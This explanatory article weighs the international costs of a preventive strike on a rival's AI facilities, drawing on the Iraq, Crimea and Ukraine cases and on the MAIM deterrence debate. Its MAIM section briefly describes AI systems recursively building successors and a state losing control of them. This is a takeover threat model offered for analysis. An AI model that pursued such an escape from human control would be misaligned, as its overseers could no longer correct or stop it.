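# Expected international costs of a preventive strike on a rival's AI facilities

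## What a preventive strike on AI facilities is, and what counts as its cost

A preventive strike on AI facilities is an attack by one state on the data centres, chip factories or power supplies behind another state's advanced AI, meant to stop a threat that the attacker expects to form later. A pre-emptive strike, by contrast, is one that a state makes because it believes it is about to be attacked. Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that had not yet started up, is the usual example of prevention.

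Some strategists think that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, could move on quickly to superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all of them. That state might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist. A government that believed this about a rival would have a motive to strike early. It could be right about the rival and still badly misjudge how other countries would penalize it for the strike.

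### The CNAS report of August 2026

Policy analysts in Washington now discuss the option openly. On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank there, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific security programme and a former national security staffer in the Obama administration. Stokes does not predict when AGI will arrive, but considers how it would shift power between the United States and China if it were imminent or already existed. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and would sometimes fail. He also doubts that AGI guides China's AI community in the way it guides Silicon Valley.

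Stokes ends with nine recommendations to US policymakers. One is to run a scenario exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese effort to develop AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and a third is to open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China. The nine do not include bombing, and the executive summary does not mention strikes.

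Elsewhere in the report, Stokes does say the government should consider the feasibility of diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures (kinetic meaning physical attacks with missiles, bombs or drones), including strikes on data centres before China has AGI. He discussed the necessary preparation at an online event in early September. The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026; roughly, "US think tank lists 'bombing China's AI data centres' as an option") reported his argument that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need before deciding that extreme measures were necessary. He compared the task to the early nuclear age, when officials had to learn the science of the weapons and work back from it to policy. He also conceded that such options could lead to full-scale war between the two countries.

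Within days, journalists had turned this into a call for strikes. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) wrote in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that a US think tank "proposes attacking" Chinese data centres. In the United States, Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) summed up Stokes's idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". Wilkins also joined a sentence from the report about bombing to Stokes's spoken remark about intelligence requirements, so that the "particulars" Stokes wanted officials to think through looked like those of a bombing campaign. A week later, the headline of *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), from the German technology site WinFuture, announced a "crazy proposal" that the US "should" bomb China's AGI data centres, although the article's first paragraph has Stokes advising the government to examine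 its options. Even the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, logged the report as a proposal for strikes. CNAS's own newsletter, *Sharper* (2026), had presented the report as a study of the choices and risks facing both sides.

The headlines misstated the recommendation but were closer to right about the subject, since an exercise on when to intervene treats intervention as a real option, and Stokes did list bombing. The reaction came anyway. A former editor of China's *Global Times* wanted Beijing to treat any such strike as a declaration of war, and an American arms analyst called the idea reckless.

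### The legal baseline

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits member states from threatening or using force against one another's territory or independence. The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs".

Most governments and most international lawyers conclude that preventive force is unlawful without the UN Security Council's approval. They disagree about pre-emption. Some read Article 51 of the UN Charter strictly and require an attack to have begun. Others accept self-defence against an imminent attack and trace the rule to the *Caroline* affair of 1837. After that affair, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming". In 2004 a high-level UN panel accepted self-defence against imminent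 attacks, but held that a state facing a more distant threat should bring its evidence to the Security Council. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel for its preventive strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

A minority rejects imminence as the test because some weapons can do enormous damage with little warning. George W. Bush's administration adopted this position in its 2002 National Security Strategy. John Yoo, a lawyer in Bush's Justice Department, argued that a state should weigh how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, as well as how soon it might come. A government could try to extend this reasoning to AI by claiming that it would have no chance to resist once a rival had superintelligence. That argument would be weak, because training a model is not an attack, and even the Bush administration rested its formal case for invading Iraq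 mainly on existing Security Council resolutions.

A strike on AI facilities would therefore almost always count as preventive. It could count as pre-emptive if the attacker had good evidence that the rival was about to use a system as a weapon, for instance in a crippling cyberattack. That moment may be hard to identify. Stokes concedes that AGI may emerge gradually and without observable signs, in which case no clear date would separate a strike that was too early from one that was too late.

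The law on whether a state may use force is also separate from the law on how it must fight. A group of lawyers writing in Just Security about Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf set aside whether Iran had breached the UN Charter, because the law of armed conflict binds both aggressor and victim. An attacker could therefore break the law twice, first by striking at all and again by hitting a civilian site.

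The illegality of a strike counts as a cost only through its effect on what other governments do. The United States, China and Russia can each veto any Security Council resolution against them, and no court can compel them to pay compensation. But a breach of the UN Charter gives other governments a public reason to impose sanctions, and makes it harder for an ally's ministers to explain to their parliament why the bombers flew from their airfields.

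### What a state could attack, and how

Advanced AI depends on a few physical and human inputs, and the likely costs of a strike vary with which one it hits. Data centres house the compute (chips and computing power) that companies use to train and run models. Many are dual-use facilities that also serve banks, hospitals and shops. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which The Intercept (2026) called the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centres in military history. Iran was retaliating for US and Israeli bombing, not trying to stop an AI programme.

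Fabs, the factories that make the chips, are far fewer and harder to replace. The most advanced ones are concentrated in Taiwan, so an attacker targeting a rival's chip supply might have to strike a third country. Power plants and grids also supply homes. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* names compute and energy infrastructure as the targets of the kinetic strikes some strategists forecast. An attacker might also kill researchers and engineers, who in most circumstances are civilians.

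A trained model is a very large file of numbers. A spy can copy it and a saboteur can corrupt it, but a copy stored elsewhere survives the bombing of the building where the company trained it. Bombing is therefore much less useful once the feared system exists, but most of its cost remains.

The measures escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattack and finally kinetic strikes. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, and a state that catches foreign spies usually does no more than expel diplomats or prosecute. Covert sabotage is damage done in secret by a state that does not admit it. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010. The United States and Israel are widely believed to be responsible, but neither has officially acknowledged it. In an open cyberattack, the attacker admits its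 part or does little to hide it. Many governments hold that a cyber operation amounts to a use of force when its effects resemble those of a bomb, so some open cyberattacks would count as force and others would not.

Stokes expects the cost to jump between cyberattacks and bombing. Wilkins quotes his view that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", but Stokes writes that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. It is much less clear how much of sabotage's lower cost would remain after attribution, when someone establishes and says publicly who did it.

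### The kinds of international cost

International cost means the harm an attacker suffers from the reactions of other states, foreign publics and foreign markets. It excludes the attacker's domestic politics and the harm to the victims, except where that harm leads others to act. A low international cost therefore does not show that an attack was justified.

Retaliation by the target is the consequence with the widest range, from expelled diplomats to war. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In one, similar to what strategists call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rated its risk of war "high", the same as for an American race for dominance and above the "mid" for light regulation, and listed escalation among its main drawbacks.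 These ratings are the judgement of two researchers at an institute that campaigns for an international halt to dangerous AI development, and are not derived from data.

Other countries can impose sanctions, such as trade bans, asset freezes, and limits on banks and technology. They can also vote against the attacker at the UN or expel it from international bodies. Voting has almost no consequences for the countries that do it, so their votes are weak evidence of what they will do next. Refusing bases and help has more tangible effects. When the United States bombed Libya in 1986, France and Spain denied it their airspace, and the aircraft that set out from Britain had to take a long detour over the Atlantic, which used extra fuel and hours of flying time. The UN General Assembly's condemnation of the raid later that year had no measurable effect on the US Air Force.

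Loss of standing with foreign publics happens more slowly and is harder to quantify. It shows up in opinion surveys, and it matters mostly because foreign governments find it easier to refuse an unpopular country's requests.

The last item is economic damage that returns to the attacker, which can happen without anyone deciding to punish it. Companies in the attacking state buy chips, rent cloud services and sell to the target's customers, and share prices and shipping insurance react within hours. Government policy can add to the market reaction. During the Suez crisis of 1956, investors sold sterling, and the United States, Britain's closest ally, blocked the international loan that would have supported the currency. Britain was winning on the ground but accepted a ceasefire in early November. The United States kept blocking the loan until December, when Britain committed to withdrawing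 its troops.

### Expected cost

Nobody planning a strike knows which of these costs will follow. The standard tool is expected cost: list the possible outcomes, multiply the cost of each by its probability, and add up the results. With probabilities p that sum to 1 and costs C,

E(C) = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … + pₙCₙ

Suppose a government is considering a kinetic strike on a rival's data centres and sees three possible outcomes. The figures below are invented and are percentages of the attacker's yearly national income.

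| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests and light sanctions | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Broad sanctions, lost bases, limited retaliation | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| War with the target | 5% | 200 | 10.0 |
| Expected cost | | | 13.2 |

The most likely outcome costs 1, but the expected cost is 13.2, and about three quarters of that comes from war, which has a 5% chance. Doubling the cost of the broad sanctions raises the total only to 15.7. Doubling the probability of war, with the extra five points taken from the mildest outcome, raises it to about 23, and cutting that probability to 1% lowers it to about 5. Two advisers who agree on the effects of sanctions and lost allies could therefore reach totals that differ fourfold because one puts the chance of war at 1% and the other at 10%.

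The sum should include only the costs that the strike adds. If war was coming anyway, its full cost should not be included, and a government that thinks its rival's AI would lead to war will use this argument. The sum also leaves out benefits, so a government would have to weigh the 13.2 against the value of stopping the rival, multiplied by the chance that the strike stops it.

An average can mislead when one of the outcomes is ruinous. A cost of 200, or two years' income, is modest for a war between nuclear powers, and many people would refuse a 5% chance of such a war whatever the average cost. The probability in that row is also the hardest to estimate, since no nuclear power has bombed another's homeland to stop a technology. Estimates for sanctions, lost allies and damaged reputation can at least draw on cases in which large states used force without authorisation and other countries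 decided how to respond.

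## What the United States paid for Iraq, and Russia for Crimea and Ukraine

Most of the evidence comes from the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Iraq is the closest to a preventive strike in its stated purpose. The Bush administration said it had to disarm Saddam Hussein before he could use weapons of mass destruction, which he turned out not to have. All three cases can be compared on UN votes, sanctions and their effect on GDP, frozen assets, trade, help from allies, and foreign opinion before and after.

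### Iraq, 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, in Resolution 1441. Early in 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution that would have cleared the way for force. France said it would veto the draft, and the sponsors withdrew it on 17 March. The invasion began three days later. Neither the Council nor the General Assembly condemned it. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called it illegal in a BBC interview in September 2004, but his statement had no consequences.

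Within about two months of the invasion, the Security Council was working with the occupiers. Resolution 1483, adopted on 22 May 2003 by 14 votes to none with Syria absent, recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, lifted the trade sanctions on Iraq, and let the two governments spend Iraq's oil income through a development fund. France, Germany and Russia, the main opponents of the war, voted for it, though it did not retroactively approve the invasion. In October they also voted for a resolution that authorised a multinational force under American command. Refusing to cooperate would have hurt Iraqis, who needed to sell their oil, more than it hurt the occupiers. A bombing raid leaves no occupation to manage, so other governments would not have this reason to cooperate afterwards.

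No state imposed sanctions on the United States or froze its assets for invading Iraq. The larger cost came from other governments' decisions to stay out of the war. In the Gulf War of 1991, which the Security Council had authorised, the United States spent about $61 billion and its allies reimbursed about $54 billion. Nobody reimbursed it on that scale for the Iraq war, for which Congress had provided roughly $815 billion by 2014. At a donors' conference in Madrid in October 2003, other countries and the development banks pledged about $13 billion for reconstruction, much of it as loans. Foreign troops in the coalition peaked at around 25,000, compared with a peak of about 170,000 American troops.

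The lack of authorisation does not explain the whole difference. The air and ground campaign of 1991 lasted about six weeks, and allies would have been very unlikely to refund most of the cost of an eight-year occupation under any resolution. But if they had covered even a tenth of the $815 billion in a better-supported war, the United States would have saved about $80 billion, more than any other international cost of the war that can be put in dollars.

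Turkey's refusal had the most direct military effect. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 for a motion to let some 62,000 American troops open a northern front from Turkish soil, but 19 members abstained, which left the motion just short of the majority it needed. The US government had offered Turkey billions of dollars in grants and loans in return for access. An army division whose equipment was waiting on ships off the Turkish coast had to send it round to Kuwait, and missed the start of the war. Other opponents were more accommodating than their speeches suggested. Germany let American forces use their German bases and its airspace throughout, and in November 2004 Iraq's creditors in the Paris Club, including France, Germany and Russia, agreed to cancel 80% of what Iraq owed them.

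In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell between 2002 and 2003 from 63% to 43% in France, from 61% to 45% in Germany and from 61% to 15% in Indonesia. The French figure was 39% by 2006 but rose to 75% in 2009, after Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush, and the Indonesian figure recovered to 63%. The loss lasted most of a decade and then largely reversed when the leader changed. It had some consequences in the meantime, including in Spain, where about nine in ten people had opposed the war in polls. In March 2004 Spanish voters elected a government that brought home the country's 1,300 soldiers within weeks.

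#### The French trade studies

Economists have looked for a trade effect mainly between the United States and France, whose quarrel over Iraq was the loudest. Michaels and Zhi (2010) estimated in *Freedom Fries*, the best-known study, that worsening attitudes reduced trade between the two countries by about 9%, and that trade in inputs (goods that firms buy to make other goods) probably fell by about 8%.

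In the working-paper version, Michaels and Zhi (2007) compared the change in US trade with France after 2002 with the change in US trade with other eurozone or OECD members, using data from 1999 to 2005. That version gave a higher figure for imports, with American purchases from France falling by about 15% and American sales to France by about 8%, relative to the comparison countries. Quantities fell, while prices changed little. France's trade with other rich countries grew faster from 2002, so the fall did not reflect a general slump in French trade. As a check, Michaels and Zhi repeated the calculation for each other eurozone country as though it had been the one in the quarrel. France's result was the second most negative, after Luxembourg's, which makes the effect look real but also suggests that a drop of this size could occasionally occur without a quarrel.

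Most of this loss came from American buyers cutting back, not from foreigners punishing the United States. Michaels and Zhi judged that relations worsened more because American attitudes changed than because French ones did. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who viewed France favourably fell from 83% in February 2002 to 35% in March 2003. Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's National Security Advisor, reportedly told associates to punish France. The loss was also small. The working paper's estimates come to about $7 billion of trade in 2005, or roughly 0.05% of American GDP, and lost trade costs a country much less than its face value because buyers and sellers find substitutes.

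The wine boycott got more attention at the time, but its effect is even more doubtful. One estimate from sales data found French wine sales 26% lower at the boycott's peak and 13% lower over six months. A second team, using data on nearly 4,700 brands, found no effect after accounting for the usual drop in sales after the holidays and the fact that French wine had been losing ground for years. Sonal Pandya and Rajkumar Venkatesan, who studied supermarket brands that sounded French, warned that trade between two countries is a poor guide to whether people are boycotting, according to the University of Virginia's *Study Tracks U.S. Boycott of French-Sounding Products During 2003 Iraq War*. French companies still had $143.3 billion of direct investments in the United States in 2003, and the Congressional Research Service (2005) described most business between the two countries as uncontroversial.

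### Crimea, 2014

Russian troops without insignia took control of Crimea at the end of February 2014. Crimea held a referendum under their watch on 16 March, and Russia annexed the peninsula two days later. Very few people died. Thirteen members of the Security Council voted for a draft resolution declaring the referendum invalid, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained. On 27 March the General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to pass Resolution 68/262, which affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and rejected the referendum as a basis for changing Crimea's status. Belarus and Armenia, both members of Russia's military alliance, voted against the resolution, and Kazakhstan, another member, abstained.

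In 2014 the other seven members of the G8 suspended Russia, which never rejoined, and moved the June summit from Sochi to Brussels. That April the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, took away the Russian delegation's voting rights. It restored them in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea.

Western sanctions began with travel bans and asset freezes on a few dozen officials and businessmen. The European Union adopted broader measures only at the end of July, four months after the annexation of Crimea. By then Russia was backing an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and on 17 July a missile from rebel-held territory had brought down a Malaysian airliner, killing all 298 people on board. The new measures restricted long-term lending to big state banks and exports of arms, military-use technology and some oil equipment. The EU did not restrict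 gas, and no Western government froze the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia banned most food imports from the countries that had imposed sanctions.

The sanctions on Russia in those years were therefore a response to more than Crimea, so it's difficult to say what the annexation alone would have cost. Even together, the sanctions had a modest effect. In 2015 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that sanctions and Russia's counter-sanctions would at first lower output by 1 to 1.5%, and that the loss could reach 9% over the medium term if they lasted. In 2019, with more data, it found that sanctions had taken only about 0.2 percentage points a year off growth between 2014 and 2018, or around 1% of GDP in total. Lower oil prices had taken off roughly three times as much. Oil had fallen from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in January 2016, and much of the damage seen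 in Russia's 2015 recession and the halving of the rouble came from that fall rather than from sanctions.

Russia's trade shifted a little after it annexed Crimea. In May 2014 Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, signed a 30-year contract to supply China, which Russian officials valued at $400 billion. Europe kept buying Russian gas, and in September 2015 Gazprom and several large European energy companies agreed to build Nord Stream 2, a second pair of pipelines direct from Russia to Germany. NATO's members reacted more sharply than the EU's gas buyers did. In September 2014 they promised to move towards spending 2% of GDP on defence, and from 2017 they stationed troops in Poland and the Baltic states.

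Western opinion of Russia fell about as steeply as opinion of the United States had in 2003. Pew found that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Russia rose from 43% in 2013 to 72% in 2014, and that the typical share in the European countries it surveyed rose from just over half to about three quarters. Russia became more popular in China, however.

### Ukraine, 2022

Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution the day after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. On 2 March the General Assembly deplored the aggression in Resolution ES-11/1, by 141 votes to 5. The 35 countries that abstained, including China, India and South Africa, held about half the world's population. A similar resolution won 141 votes again a year later. In February 2025 a Ukrainian text won only 93, and the United States,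 by then under Donald Trump, voted against it alongside Russia.

#### Reserves and export controls

On 26 February 2022, in the first week of the invasion, the United States, the EU, Britain and Canada announced that they would immobilise the Russian central bank's reserves, which they had not done in 2014. Russia still owns the money but cannot use it. About $300 billion of its $640 billion was within their reach, equal to around a sixth of Russia's 2021 GDP. Most of this was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. The G7 agreed in 2024 to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from the profits on these assets. The EU made the freeze open-ended in December 2025, but its leaders then chose to fund a €90 billion loan to Ukraine by borrowing on the EU's own credit rather than using the frozen assets, partly because Belgium feared that it would be liable if Russia sued.

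The freeze hurt Russia less than its size suggests, at least at first. Energy prices rose so much in 2022 that Russia earned a record trade surplus of well over $200 billion, which met much of the need for the reserves. Russia could also recover the money in a peace settlement, so the $300 billion is an upper limit on this part of the cost.

More than 30 governments also banned exports to Russia of advanced chips and other technology with military uses. Shipments dropped in the spring of 2022 and then partly recovered, because traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere resold Western parts at higher prices. An attacker under such controls pays more and waits longer for chips, but still gets many of them.

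#### Trade moved to China and India

Russia's share of the EU's imports of goods fell from about 9% before the invasion to under 2% by 2025. Its trade with China grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024. India bought almost no Russian crude before the war, but by 2023 Russia was supplying more than a third of India's crude imports. Most of Russia's oil found buyers, although its crude sold at times for more than $25 a barrel below the international benchmark in early 2023, and Russian companies had to assemble a "shadow fleet" of old tankers to carry it without Western insurance or shipping.

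#### GDP

In April 2022 the IMF forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by between 1 and 2%, then grew by about 4% in 2023 and more than 4% in 2024. In December 2023 the US Treasury's sanctions economists argued that the economy was over 5% smaller than forecasters had predicted before the invasion. That gap is more relevant than the growth rates because it compares Russia with what it would otherwise have been. But the estimate comes from a government that was imposing the sanctions, and it includes the effects of the war itself, such as the departure of hundreds of thousands of workers.

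GDP also overstates how well a country at war is doing, because it counts shells and soldiers' pay as output. According to BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, Russia's war-related sectors have expanded rapidly while the rest of the economy has hardly grown. Growth slowed to 1% in 2025 and was weaker still in the first half of 2026. In October 2026 the IMF lowered its growth forecast to 0.9% for both 2026 and 2027 (Meduza, *IMF lowers forecast for Russia's economic growth*, 2026), and the World Bank's figures are slightly lower. The IMF thought that high energy prices were supporting Russia's economy even though Ukrainian strikes had cut its oil supplies. BOFIT expects the government to run deficits for years and finds that they have become harder to finance, but concludes that Russia can still sustain the war.

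#### Sanctions in late 2026

Nearly five years into the war in Ukraine, the EU is still adding sanctions and the United States is removing some. In July 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a 21st package, which extended a ban on transactions to another 32 Russian banks and, for the first time, covered ships that assist the shadow fleet, according to Xinhua's *EU agrees on 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026). In October their foreign ministers added about 1,600 people and organisations to the sanctions list, its largest single expansion of the war. Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026) called this the 22nd package, but the European Commission gave that number to a separate proposal on 23 November. That proposal covers the electricity sector for the first time, according to *Еврокомиссия представила 22-й пакет санкций против России* (2026)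 in the Russian business daily Kommersant.

In September 2026, Congress passed a law that would have put tariffs of up to 100% on goods from the five largest importers of Russian oil or gas, a group that includes China and India. Both countries had objected to the bill. Trump signed it, then waived its main provisions in October, days before they were due to take effect. Reuters' *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect* (2026) cited analysts who said the measures could have raised oil prices further weeks before the midterm elections, when the war on Iran had already made fuel expensive for Americans. A week before the waiver, the US Treasury had licensed sales of Russian diesel until April 2027. Trump said Russia would supply more than 300,000 tons immediately and larger amounts later, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US eases Russian diesel sanctions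 after Trump-Putin deal*. The US has also invited Putin to the G20 summit it hosts this December, as Singh and Ward (2026) noted, although the G7 has kept him out of its own group since 2014.

#### Allies and opinion

Belarus let Russia invade from its territory, Iran supplied drones, and North Korea sent shells and, from late 2024, soldiers. None of Russia's other formal allies sent troops. Finland joined NATO in 2023, more than doubling the length of Russia's land border with the alliance, and Sweden joined in 2024. The most expensive reaction was probably the arming and financing of Ukraine. The Kiel Institute, a German research centre, counted about €267 billion in aid from governments in roughly the first three years. Nothing similar happened after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, although Iran armed militias there that the Pentagon later blamed for about 600 American deaths.

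In 2022, Pew found that a median of 85% across 18 countries, most of them rich democracies, had an unfavourable view of Russia. In Poland, only 2% had a favourable view, down from about a third in 2019. But in India, 57% saw Russia favourably in 2023, and the government kept buying Russian oil with little pressure from voters to stop.

### The three cases side by side

| | Iraq 2003 | Crimea 2014 | Ukraine 2022 |
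|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | No condemnation; Resolution 1483 accepted the occupation, 14–0 | Resolution 68/262: 100 for, 11 against, 58 abstentions | Resolution ES-11/1: 141 for, 5 against, 35 abstentions |
| Sanctions | None | Individuals, bank lending, arms, some oil technology | Banks, oil, chips, thousands of people and firms; still growing in the EU, easing in the US |
| Estimated effect on GDP | Too small to measure | About 1% in total, 2014–18 (IMF) | Over 5% below forecast by late 2023, war effects included (US Treasury) |
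| Frozen assets | None | Individuals and companies | About $300 billion of state reserves |
| Trade | About 9% less with France, mostly by American choice | Some lost with Europe; new gas contract with China | Most EU trade lost; oil moved to China and India at a discount |
| Allies | Turkey refused a front; little money from others | Two allies voted with Russia, one abstained | Help from Belarus, Iran and North Korea; NATO gained two members |
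| Opinion | Favourable views in France 63% to 43% in a year | Unfavourable views in the US 43% to 72% in a year | Median 85% unfavourable in 18 countries; 57% favourable in India |

The United States and Russia differed much more in the sanctions they faced than in how far foreign opinion turned against them. French opinion of the United States fell in 2003 about as much as American opinion of Russia fell in 2014, but only Russia faced sanctions.

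### Why the costs differed

The United States was hard to punish over Iraq because it was the largest economy, issued the main reserve currency and guaranteed the security of most of the countries that might have punished it. The sections on Iran return to why powerful attackers are hard to punish. But power can't explain why the international penalties on Russia were several times larger in 2022 than in 2014, because Russia was about as strong in both years.

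The scale and duration of the fighting fit the sanctions response well in the two Russian cases. Crimea was over in three weeks with hardly any deaths, and the EU did little until an airliner was shot down. The 2022 invasion became the largest war in Europe since 1945, and each new massacre or missile attack gave ministers a reason to agree on another sanctions package. Iraq does not fit, because nobody sanctioned the United States even though the war lasted more than eight years and documented Iraqi civilian deaths had passed 100,000 by the end of 2011.

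How exposed governments were to the effects of their own sanctions predicts which sanctions they chose better than whether they imposed any. The EU relied heavily on Russian gas in 2014 and even more in 2021. It imposed weak sanctions the first time and severe ones the second, so dependence did not determine how severe they were. But both times it left out pipeline gas at the start. The American waivers of October 2026 follow the same pattern, with diesel instead of gas. Governments seem willing to punish an attacker until their own voters notice the cost.

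Warnings beforehand may also matter. In December 2021 the G7 countries told Russia that an invasion would bring "massive consequences and severe cost", and officials spent the winter drafting export controls, which is partly why they could act within days. In 2014 Western governments had prepared nothing, and in 2003 France threatened a veto but never sanctions. This doesn't show that warnings cause punishment, since governments that already intend to punish are the most likely to warn. The G7 also did not list the measures in advance. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said afterwards that nobody forecasting the sanctions had imagined a freeze on the central bank's reserves. Russia had been building up those reserves since 2015 to protect itself from sanctions, so its planners had badly underestimated a risk they had thought about for years.

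Another difference is that Russia annexed land, and many governments with disputed borders of their own have reason to fear that precedent. The United States said from the start that it would leave Iraq, and it formally returned sovereignty in June 2004. If taking territory is what mattered, a state that bombed a data centre and took no land would be more like the United States in 2003 than like Russia.

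Three cases are too few to separate five explanations. The reading that fits best is that the attacker's power and the punishing countries' own exposure limited the penalties they could impose, while the scale and length of the war determined how close they came to that limit. On this reading, a single night's raid would draw relatively light sanctions, provided that nothing followed it. The attacker may not control whether that condition holds. In 2014, the downing of an airliner, which Russia had not planned, led to the heavier sanctions.

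### How far the cases carry over to AI facilities

All three cases were invasions or annexations, not raids on a technology programme, so a raid could cost less or more than they did. Most of what Iraq cost the United States, including the money that allies did not contribute, arose from an occupation that a raid would not require. But a raid on chips or cloud services could directly damage third countries, few of which suffered much economic harm from the invasion of Iraq. Governments may react more strongly when they suffer losses themselves than when they only disapprove.

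The cases are also a selected sample. Bush and Putin both attacked because they expected to be able to withstand the consequences. The sample leaves out leaders who expected a ruinous response and held back, so an average over actual wars will understate the consequences those leaders would have faced.

Above all, neither target could hit back on equal terms. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s. Ukraine has done real damage to Russian refineries with drones and missiles, but it can't threaten to destroy Russian cities. War with the target was the largest item in the previous section's invented calculation. Iraq, Crimea and Ukraine offer no evidence on how likely such a war would be if the target had nuclear weapons and an economy the size of China's.

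## The view that a great power would accept the costs

Some strategists think that a great power would risk war to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first. The best-known case for this view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. The paper introduced the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). That September, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre, replied to the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

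### The argument for MAIM

On this view, a state that alone had AI scientists better than any human ones could invent new missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than its rivals could copy them. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise this speed more than any one weapon. If the new defences could stop nuclear retaliation, nuclear weapons would no longer protect the other powers. Promises would not help either, because Russia, for instance, would not believe the United States if it promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

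Hendrycks and Khoja expect the lead to come from an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A country that started one could quickly pull far ahead. It could also lose control of the resulting systems, so even its allies would have reason to want the recursion stopped.

AI projects are also easier to damage than to defend, at least for now. The largest training runs need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings too big and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix these weaknesses would spend time and money that it needed to stay ahead. A government that sees a rival nearing superintelligence can therefore still act against the project. The 2025 paper predicts that it will, because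 "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

### From prediction to deterrence

MAIM is meant to turn this danger into restraint. If every power expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, the bid is no longer worth making. MAIM deters by threatening to make the bid fail, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack and so needs weapons that survive the first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since a developer may hold back for fear of sabotage even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They call such sabotage preemption, although most of it would be preventive.

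*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not any government adopts MAIM as a policy. It recommends that states make this less dangerous by starting with mild measures, telling rivals what would provoke harsher ones, accepting inspections, and building data centres far from cities. A reader can accept either the prediction or the recommendation without the other. Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's lobbying arm, blurred the difference in *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* when he called the paper "not a theoretical exercise" but "a call to action".

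The international costs of a strike matter to MAIM even if nobody ever attacks, because a threat deters only if the rival believes that the threatening state would accept the costs of carrying it out. The heavier the likely sanctions and retaliation, the weaker the deterrent. Critics at RAND, an American research institute, argued that even a credible threat may not persuade anyone to stop, because giving up an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat would still be useful, because the rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose safer methods, and would reveal its intentions if it pressed on anyway.

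### Strike or accept

The choice facing the threatened state can be put as an inequality. It should strike if

p × L > E(C)

where p is the probability that the rival will otherwise come to dominate it, L is the loss it would then suffer, and E(C) is the expected cost of the strike. The invented example in the first section put E(C) at 13.2% of a year's national income, most of it from a 5% chance of a war costing 200. Suppose that domination would be exactly as bad as that war, so that L is also 200.

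| Probability of domination (p) | Expected loss without a strike (p × L) | Compared with 13.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | Accept |
| 10% | 20 | Strike |
| 50% | 100 | Strike |

The break-even probability is 6.6%, and doubling the cost of broad sanctions and lost bases would raise it only to about 7.9%. A government that reasons this way will care much more about its estimate of p than about how angry other countries would be.

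The simple version also overstates the case for striking because it assumes that a strike always removes the danger. If a strike works only half the time, its expected savings halve and the break-even probability rises to 13.2%. A government that put p at 10% should then not strike.

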